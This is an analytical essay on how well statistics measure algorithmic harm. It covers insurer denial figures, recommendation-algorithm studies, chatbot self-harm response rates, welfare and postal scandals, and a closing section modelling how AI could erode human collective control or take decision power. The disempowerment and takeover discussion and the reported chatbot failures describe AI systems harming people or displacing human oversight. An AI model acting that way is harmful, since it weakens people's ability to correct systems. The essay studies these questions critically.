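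The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Their footnote cites a study by KFF, a health research organisation, of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Those plans mostly cover people too young for Medicare, so the complaint does not establish what share of nH Predict's denials anyone appealed. UnitedHealth Group denies the 0.2% figure but offers no other. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, repeated it in its account of the lawsuit as the share of denials that "members" appealed, without mentioning the type of plan in that sentence. But for Medicare Advantage, KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed about 10% of refused requests for prior authorisation in 2022, though that figure covers all insurers and all kinds of care.

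If we nevertheless accept the plaintiffs' two numbers, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, 18 denials were wrong and two were right, but nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. The share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. If patients appealed 10% of denials and won at the same rate, there would be 900 known errors, and the lowest possible share would rise to 9%.

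The reversal rate would equal the error rate only if wrongly and correctly denied patients were equally likely to appeal. Patients with a strong case probably appeal more often. If wrongly denied patients were nine times as likely to appeal as the rest, a 90% reversal rate would mean that half of all denials were wrong. If they were 81 times as likely, it would mean that only 10% were wrong. But wrongly denied patients could also appeal less often. The plaintiffs argue that the insurer counts on its patients being too ill or too poor to appeal. If that made wrongly denied patients half as likely to appeal as the rest, about 95% of denials would be wrong.

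Appeals are also an imperfect test of who was right. An insurer may lose because the doctor sent better records the second time. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group confirms that he appealed and that his care after the denial remained uncovered, but his estate maintains that the denial was wrong.

A denial can also be wrong even when the program's prediction was right. Measuring the program's error rate would require counting all the patients it assessed, including those whose care the insurer paid for in full. The company told reporters in 2023 that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). If that is true, its staff made the errors, although the plaintiffs reply that employees who departed from the program's predictions lost their jobs.

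BenefitsPRO (2023), another trade publication, did explain that the 90% came from appeals. A reader who remembers only "90% error rate" won't know that. The true error rate could still be close to 90%, but nothing in the complaint shows that it is.

The same dispute has produced better evidence. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that a Senate subcommittee found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This compares all claims before and after the change, so it does not depend on who appealed, but it does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong. A review of a random sample of denials by independent doctors who did not know what the program had predicted would come much closer to answering that.

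### Do recommendation algorithms radicalise people?

One famous story about algorithms concerns YouTube's recommendations, whose effects researchers have measured many times. In *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), Kevin Roose profiled Caleb Cain, a young college dropout from West Virginia who spent years watching far-right videos that YouTube recommended to him. Cain gave Roose his viewing history of more than 12,000 videos. The account is detailed and credible, but Roose chose Cain because Cain had been radicalized. Millions of others saw YouTube's recommendations in those years and never became radicals.

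For *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Hosseinmardi and colleagues analysed the browsing of a broad sample of about 310,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to far-right videos. What people watched on YouTube mostly matched their tastes elsewhere on the web. Observing real users cannot fully separate what the algorithm offers from what people want, so other researchers have used automated accounts.

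Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 such accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). YouTube offered partisan accounts videos that matched their politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they followed more recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. Channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but over 36% of the accounts encountered at least one. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure, but they would leave very different impressions.

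In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people and then let some of the accounts follow only the recommendations. Those accounts ended up with videos that were less partisan, on average, than the ones the real people had chosen. But YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos, so later audits tested a different system from the one Cain had used and don't prove that he was mistaken about his own experience.

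Audits measure what people see, but finding out whether it changes their minds takes an experiment. Around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues studied more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, replacing the ranked feeds of some users with a chronological one for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not change significantly. In a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts people saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had temporarily altered its standard feed around the election to suppress unreliable news, which may have made the algorithm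 look less harmful in the first experiment than it usually is.

More recent results conflict. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) describes four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a video site built to resemble YouTube, with either balanced or slanted recommendations. The researchers found little consistent effect on opinions about policy. But each participant used the site only briefly, and the researchers acknowledge that small effects are hard to detect even in experiments of this size.

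By contrast, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) found an effect. The researchers used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Participants shown fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms felt about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and those shown more felt cooler by a similar amount. That is a small change for one person, but the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the American public.

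In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on several questions. For instance, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because users kept following the conservative activists they had discovered while it was on. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party.

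The studies agree better than their headlines suggest, because they tested different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the most hostile posts, while the Meta experiments changed the whole ranking or the share of like-minded sources. The asymmetry on X may also explain the null result on Facebook, where Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. On present evidence, recommendation algorithms probably don't routinely turn ordinary users into extremists, but they do appear to have some political effect, at least on X.

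All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people at a time, so they could not measure what happens when politicians and newspapers adapt to an algorithm over ten years. The shift on X would never have entered an incident database, because no user could have detected it from her own feed. Gauthier and colleagues needed a comparison group to find it.

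## How common are algorithmic harms, and compared with what?

The number of reported AI incidents can rise because people report more of them, because people use AI more, or because each use does more harm. Only the last would mean that the technology is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues, who described the filters that keep harms out of the databases, therefore estimate exposure and harm separately. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have happened, such as miles driven or benefit claims processed. The quantities multiply:

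reported incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals use a program for a million diagnoses in one year. It harms 100 patients, and newspapers report ten of the cases. The next year, hospitals use it for four million diagnoses, and an update halves the rate of harm per diagnosis, so it harms 200 patients. Newspapers, now more interested in such cases, report 20% of them instead of 10%, so the number of reports quadruples to 40 even though the rate of harm has halved.

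Driverless cars come close to this pattern, and the data on them are unusually good because American companies must report crashes to a regulator. The regulator recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property but injured no one. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on the market share of Waymo, the largest operator, for which they averaged two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

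Often the rate of harm can't be calculated because the total number of uses is unknown. The American Civil Liberties Union has documented about two wrongful arrests a year that followed a mistake by facial-recognition software. But nobody keeps a full count of the searches that state and local police run, so Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether the technology was becoming more or less dangerous.

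### The self-harm estimate

Each year, chatbots give millions of responses that fail to discourage suicide or self-harm, which Mengesha and colleagues call "undesired" responses. This count also needs a denominator, and they used the number of conversations in which Americans sought support on these subjects.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million | × 3 |
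| Conversations with an undesired response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Undesired share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The undesired share is the harm rate, and it fell by about 44%. (The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, though the answer it gives, 0.55, is nearly right.)

No company publishes these totals, so the researchers estimated them from other data. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, counted the 18% who are American, and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that percentage to every month of both years. From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated the undesired share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September,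 and 8% from October.

The 60% for 2024 is therefore an assumption, which nobody observed in real conversations. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, and chatbots probably do better in ordinary ones, so both totals may be much too high. If they are too high by the same factor, the error does not affect the estimated percentage fall in the rate. It would affect the estimate if the newer models improved more on the test conversations than in real ones. That is a serious possibility, since several of the suicides reported in the news followed thousands of messages.

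Mengesha and colleagues tried to quantify this uncertainty. They allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, both rough guesses, then drew random values from those ranges many times and sorted the results. "Mitigating", in which exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, received a weight of 58.6%. "Escalating", in which both grow, received 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" received the remaining 31.6%. These weights are not plain probabilities, because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws give different directions for a trend. Without that step, "mitigating" would have about 82%.

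Although the rate of undesired responses fell, their yearly number grew by two-thirds because use grew faster than the models improved. A health official deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire needs the number of people affected, while an engineer comparing two versions of a chatbot needs the rate.

The yearly totals also obscure a rise and fall in weekly undesired responses. On the researchers' own inputs, about 34 million Americans used chatbots weekly in January 2024. If 0.15% of them had such a conversation and 60% of those conversations went badly, there were about 31,000 undesired responses a week. That number rose well above 100,000 by the summer of 2025 and then fell to about 29,000 in December, when 243 million Americans used chatbots but only 8% of such conversations went badly. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single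 year.

An undesired response need not lead to an injury, since the user may ignore it or call a friend. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits the expected loss from a system into the chance that it fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. The self-harm estimate measures only the chance of failure, and no available source shows how many of the four million conversations ended in an injury.

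A broader attempt to calculate a rate has the same difficulties on a larger scale. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sought an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They built an incident index from public incidents, lawsuits and company disclosures, and a usage index from users, messages, computing and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew by a factor of 3.77 and the usage index by a factor of 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

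Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, and his co-authors say their incident index has weak validity. They suspect that the press increasingly ignores routine failures, which would lower the ratio even if AI had not improved. Their one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall, of about 12% per message. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages grew 5.8-fold. This figure has the opposite bias, because a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them. The true improvement could lie between the two, but neither figure accounts for severity, and the team thinks the worst incidents are getting worse.

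### How often people get it wrong

A harm rate should also be compared with what would have happened without the software. Mengesha and colleagues make this point about driverless cars, whose crashes should be compared with those that human drivers would have had on the same journeys. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, made such a comparison over 56.7 million miles and reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same cities. The comparison is much harder for chatbots, because some users would otherwise have spoken to a trained counsellor and others would have told nobody.

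The best-known comparison of human and algorithmic decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), is now dated. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York City judges who decided between 2008 and 2013 whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that some judges are stricter than others although they see similar cases. They had an algorithm choose additional defendants to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, then compared the results with those of the strict judges.

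In simulations, the algorithm could have reduced pretrial crime, which here chiefly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

Later studies of real courts have produced conflicting results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined a system in which judges receive a recommendation and may override it. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, while the other 10% did better. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw risk scores in randomly selected cases. The scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and replacing the judge with them would have made the decisions worse. The two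 kinds of tool are different. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on a very large number of local cases, whereas the Wisconsin scores are calculated by assigning fixed points to a short list of factors. Neither result shows how algorithms in general compare with judges.

### Amsterdam's trial

Governments rarely measure their own staff's mistakes before letting a model take over the work, but Amsterdam did. Its caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that there would be fewer investigations and a higher share of them would be justified.

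A high share of investigations find no fraud partly because fraud is rare. A council of welfare recipients and advocates that opposed the project put the proportion of fraudulent applications at around 3%, or 300 in every 10,000. If a screener, human or machine, caught 80% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged only 5% of the honest ones, it would flag 240 fraudulent applications and 485 honest ones. About two-thirds of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. The low rate of fraud causes most of this, so software deserves no more blame for it than a careful caseworker would.

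Smart Check scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had claimed before. The city's data scientists left out gender and nationality and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on old applications, and officials investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this test, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

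Both the model and the caseworkers were biased, so a journalist who knew only about the model would have wrongly concluded that software had brought bias into a neutral process. Even so, Lighthouse Reports judges in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that this first version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The comparison has a weakness, because other officials decided which flags were wrong, and the city admits that such judgments are partly subjective.

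Even with the same model and the same applicants, which group was treated worse depends on the denominator. Among people whose applications did not need investigating, the model flagged 44% of those without Dutch citizenship and 26% of those with it. But among the people it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. Lighthouse Reports explains that this conflict between the two measures is mathematically unavoidable when the true share of faulty applications differs between groups.

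The city reduced the bias against foreigners by giving some training cases more weight and others less. It then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It led to more investigations than the caseworkers had ordered, and the share of investigations that proved justified hardly changed. The city had promised in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for citizens. It shelved the method in November 2023.

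The trial gives a reason to distrust any account of algorithmic harm that leaves out the error rate of the people who did the job before. But it is one case, and it doesn't show that caseworkers are generally as good as models. A higher threshold would probably have prevented many of the extra investigations. The model also replaced the caseworkers completely during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same new applications.

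### When everyone uses the same model

A defender of the disempowerment argument could accept every favourable comparison above and still object that an error rate per decision doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Copies of one model make the same mistake everywhere, whereas clerks' mistakes vary from office to office.

Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply for a loan at ten banks. At first, clerks at each bank wrongly refuse 10% of them, independently of the other banks. That makes 100,000 wrong refusals, an average of one per person, and practically everyone gets a loan somewhere. The banks then all adopt the same model, which wrongly refuses only 5%. Wrong refusals fall by half, to 50,000, but the same 5,000 people receive all of them and can no longer borrow from any of the banks.

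The example also shows how much a little variety helps. If one of the ten banks keeps its clerks, they refuse only 10% of those 5,000 people, so the number who cannot borrow anywhere falls to 500. With two such banks it falls to 50.

Real clerks are less independent than these. For decades many American banks refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods, so bank after bank turned away the same families without using any software. The useful comparison is therefore between how correlated algorithmic decisions are and how correlated human decisions are.

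Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate evaluators. They proved that each firm can gain by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, but both can end up with worse employees than if neither had used it. When the firms share a ranking, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the list, so nobody reassesses the applicants the algorithm underrated. This resembles the disempowerment argument in one respect, since each firm makes a sensible choice and the joint result is worse for both.

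There is some evidence that real systems share their mistakes. *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) tested commercial systems that process images, speech and text, and found that some people receive a wrong result from every system. When one system improved, it mostly improved on cases that a competitor already handled correctly, so the number of people who received a wrong result from every system rarely fell. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers may therefore provide less variety than the ten-bank example suggests.

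The market is also concentrated. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments use models from just three companies, which worries insurers because a single defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An average can conceal the risk of such an event. In 2012, new trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, reactivated old code and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes, which no one could have predicted from its average loss per trade the day before.

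But a company can also repair a shared model for all its users at once. If Mengesha and colleagues' inputs are roughly right, OpenAI's updates cut the share of undesired responses about self-harm from 60% to 8% within a few months, for hundreds of millions of users. Nobody could train that many friends and relatives to respond better. However, the repair depends on one company's willingness to make it, and customers cannot put pressure on the company by leaving if every competitor's model has the same fault.

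Monoculture is therefore a good reason not to judge algorithmic harm by error rates alone. It only partly supports the disempowerment argument, because the 5,000 people without loans can still complain to a regulator, and a parliament can still require banks to use different models.

### No base rate for losing control

Even reliable harm rates would not measure lost control, because relative disempowerment could increase while harm falls. If Smart Check had worked as planned and produced fewer wrongful investigations than the caseworkers did, the harm rate would have fallen, but the city would also have needed fewer people who know how to judge an application. That outcome would have been more informative about Kulveit and colleagues' argument than the actual failure was.

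A forecaster would like a base rate for the outcome itself, meaning how often societies lose their influence when machines take over their work. Calculating one requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to count. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing this set the reference class problem. For example, a sixty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs among sixty-year-olds, smokers and runners, and each group has a different death rate. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that no interpretation of probability escapes the difficulty entirely. An insurer can at least look for records of other smokers who run, but there are no records of other civilisations that built machines able to replace them.

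The obvious reference class is earlier waves of automation, none of which permanently deprived people of their influence. Laplace's rule turns this record into a probability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If a forecaster counts five great waves, the rule gives the next one a one in seven chance of ending in lost control. If she counts fifty separate technologies, the chance falls to one in fifty-two. She has no historical basis for choosing between the two counts. Kulveit and colleagues would reject both estimates, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest.

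They suggest a less comforting comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures may now produce more art than ever but have little influence within modern states. Nearly everyone in that group lost control, but they lost it to conquest and settlement by other people, so the comparison is a poor match for a process without invaders. Kulveit and colleagues concede that researchers lack external reference points for many of the systems they want to measure, and that nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that did not depend on people.

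### What oil states can show

The closest thing to such a state in their paper is the rentier state, which is what political scientists call the kind of oil state Kulveit described to CBS News. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government uses its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. This comparison, unlike one with past machines, addresses the relevant question of how governments act when they need their people less.

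There is evidence for the mechanism, but it is disputed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. This comparison may mislead because the countries differ in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the money.

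If Andersen and Ross are right, the income frees a government from depending on its citizens only when the government controls it. But private companies own most of today's leading AI systems. A government that taxed those companies would depend on them instead of its citizens, and they might gain the influence that the citizens lost.

Oil also seems to do more to keep dictators in power than to bring down democracies. Many of the best-known oil states had never been democracies, so their citizens had little formal influence to lose. The disempowerment argument depends on cases in which people had influence and lost it. Venezuela may be one, but it held competitive elections for four decades while relying largely on oil, and its later decline also had other causes.

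The comparison with oil states may understate the danger in one respect. Oil income can replace taxes, but an oil state still needs soldiers, police, officials and oil workers. In 1978 striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah of Iran's income and helped to bring him down within months. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could let a state replace such workers, along with the soldiers it would send against them. No state has been in that position, so we can't tell from the history of rentier states how such a state would behave or whether its people could recover their influence.

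## Is being harmed by an algorithm the same as losing collective control?

Algorithmic harm and loss of collective control can each occur without the other. An algorithm can hurt people badly in a country that can still switch it off. Collective control is people's ability, through their institutions, to notice what a system does, contest it, and change or end it. Correction is using that ability after a harm, for example when a court cancels a debt or a ministry withdraws a program.

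| | People keep collective control | People lose collective control |
|---|---|---|
| Much harm | Real: Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The government later ended it and repaid them. | Hypothetical: A welfare agency's software issues false debts. Parliament repeals the scheme, but the agency cannot pay anyone's benefits without the software, so the false debts continue. |
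| Little harm | Real: Amsterdam tried its Smart Check model on welfare applications for three months and then shelved it. | Hypothetical: AI systems run the economy and pay everyone a generous income, on terms that no vote or strike can change. |

The generous income example describes relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have no influence. Both examples of lost control are hypothetical because nobody has documented a real case on the scale of a country. More cases like Robodebt would not amount to one, however many people they hurt.

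Control is also a matter of degree, and one person can have very little of it while the public has a great deal. Three scandals that official inquiries have examined closely show how large this difference can be.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Its computers averaged a claimant's yearly income from tax records over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income the claimant had reported for each fortnight. Suppose a shop assistant earned A$13,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Her pay averages A$500 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work.

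The department then asked her to explain the difference. If she couldn't, perhaps because the shop had closed and she had kept no payslips, it declared a debt, which it could take from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. The program did its sums correctly, but people chose to treat an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and left it to her to disprove it. In the summary of his judgment on a class action by claimants, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that the flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

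*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the final settlement, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

Some claimants contested their debts and won. The benefits tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, and the government had received legal advice that the practice was unlawful. But the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions, so a claimant who won usually cleared only her own debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing decisions that involve significant points of law.

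Other checks also failed. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. The government still kept it going for almost three more years. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017. According to Canberra Daily, an anti-corruption watchdog has since found that a senior official misled that investigation, though the watchdog lacked the admissible evidence for a criminal case.

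The scheme ended after Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took up the case of a claimant, Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis. The Conversation credits the remedy to activists, journalists, politicians and the legal aid system.

The government cancelled the debts and promised to refund what it had collected. In 2021 it also paid A$112 million to settle the class action. Murphy saw little evidence then that ministers had known the scheme was unlawful, and he leaned towards seeing it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The royal commission later uncovered new evidence. In June 2026, almost eleven years after the scheme began, Beach set the 2021 settlement aside and approved another A$475 million in compensation. AAP, the Australian news agency, puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure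 seems to include all of the cancelled debts, more than half of which the government had never collected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can claim much of the cost of childcare from the tax authority, which pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, and its staff checked the claims with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

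The model influenced whom the staff checked, but people decided what happened next. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not document a few hundred euros of her own contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit, possibly tens of thousands of euros. They refused payment plans to many parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. They also stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. An anti-fraud team had singled out that agency, so those families would probably have suffered without any algorithm.

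Parents could appeal, but the highest court for such disputes, the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A wronged parent could therefore appeal at every level and still lose. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the families, pursued the matter for years. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority, and Sandra Palmen, one of the tax authority's own lawyers, wrote a memo advising it to compensate the parents, which her superiors ignored. Two journalists, one at the newspaper *Trouw* and one at the broadcaster RTL, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions until parliament opened an inquiry. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the inquiry's report of December 2020, found that the government, the legislature and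 the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many debts, though thousands of parents waited years for a full assessment of their losses. Two months after the resignation, voters could have removed Prime Minister Mark Rutte, but they again made his party the largest in parliament.

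### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a Fujitsu-owned company. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used it to record sales and cash. Bugs sometimes made the records show more cash than a branch actually had. The Post Office treated the difference as money the subpostmasters had lost or stolen, and demanded that they repay it.

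It also prosecuted many of them. In England and Wales, it mostly did so itself, without the police or state prosecutors. The courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless the defendant could produce evidence that it hadn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that courts had convicted about 1,000 people, that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation, and that at least 13 may have taken their own lives.

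Alan Bates, who lost his branch in Wales in 2003 after disputing a shortfall, brought other subpostmasters together. *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. In 2015 Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. Bates and 554 others sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon's bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal costs.

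Appeal courts then overturned some of the convictions one by one. In January 2024 a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, and in May Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single Act. By June 2025 the government had paid over £1 billion in compensation. But the Post Office was still running its branches on a later version of Horizon, because its attempt to build a replacement had failed.

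### What the corrections depended on

In all three countries, people found out what had happened, established in public that it was wrong, and made the state pay the victims. Anyone who says that algorithms have already escaped collective control has to explain how this was possible. Robodebt stopped when ministers told the department to stop it, and none of the software did anything to prevent its own removal. Officials and executives caused most of the delay by defending their earlier decisions, as they did in scandals long before computers.

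The same cases can also be read more pessimistically, because correction came slowly. The time from the first prominent warning to the concession, ruling or inquiry that settled the matter was about three years for Robodebt, more than three for the Dutch affair and ten for Horizon. By then, many victims had lost homes or marriages that no payment could restore. Such delays may be tolerable when a system stays the same for a decade, since the court's ruling will still apply to it, but much less so when its makers replace it every few months.

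Correction also relied on people in particular jobs. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people have some influence because institutions need staff, and Roll had this kind of influence. If an AI system had maintained Horizon, no former engineer could have described the work on television. The other people who exposed these scandals were mostly lawyers, reporters, tribunal members and an ombudsman's investigators. Their work is largely reading documents and writing about them, so AI could take it over too.

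Correction would not necessarily become weaker. A program that read every tribunal decision in 2017 could have found the same legal fault in Robodebt repeatedly, and a legal aid office could have used the results to help thousands of people at once. The effect would depend on who had the program. If the department alone had it, officials would have learned of the fault sooner but could still have kept quiet. Palmen's memo shows that officials can know about a problem and not act on it.

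These three successes can't show how often correction succeeds, because the list could not include a scandal that nobody exposed. Correction today is strong evidence against the claim that humanity has already lost control. It is very weak evidence against the claim that humanity could lose control later, because both Kulveit and colleagues and a sceptic would expect correction to work at present, while institutions still depend on people.

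### Counting who can decide

Tracking control itself requires a description of it that does not depend on anyone being hurt. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the policy institute RAND, uses one from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is a set of group members. It is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left.

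Their three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many members are human. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options people get to consider.

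For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can win a vote. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems replace the people.

| AI members | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
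| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI systems replace two of the five people, the number of all-human trios falls from ten to one. People still hold 60% of the seats, but they can win without an AI system's vote only if all three agree. A minimal coalition has three members in every row, so someone who tracked only its size would miss this change.

Replacement takes votes from people and gives votes to AI systems, and the numbers differ if only one of these happens. If two of the five people leave and nobody takes their seats, any two of the remaining three can win, and every such pair is human. If all five people stay and two AI systems join them, a majority takes four of the seven votes. There are 35 possible groups of four, and only five of them are all human.

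Counting coalitions can understate the influence of AI if the AI members vote alike. Suppose the two AI systems on the committee of five are copies of one model and always agree. They then win unless all three people vote against them. If each person votes by tossing a coin, the pair is on the winning side seven times out of eight, and each person only five times out of eight. If all five members voted independently this way, each would be on the winning side eleven times out of sixteen.

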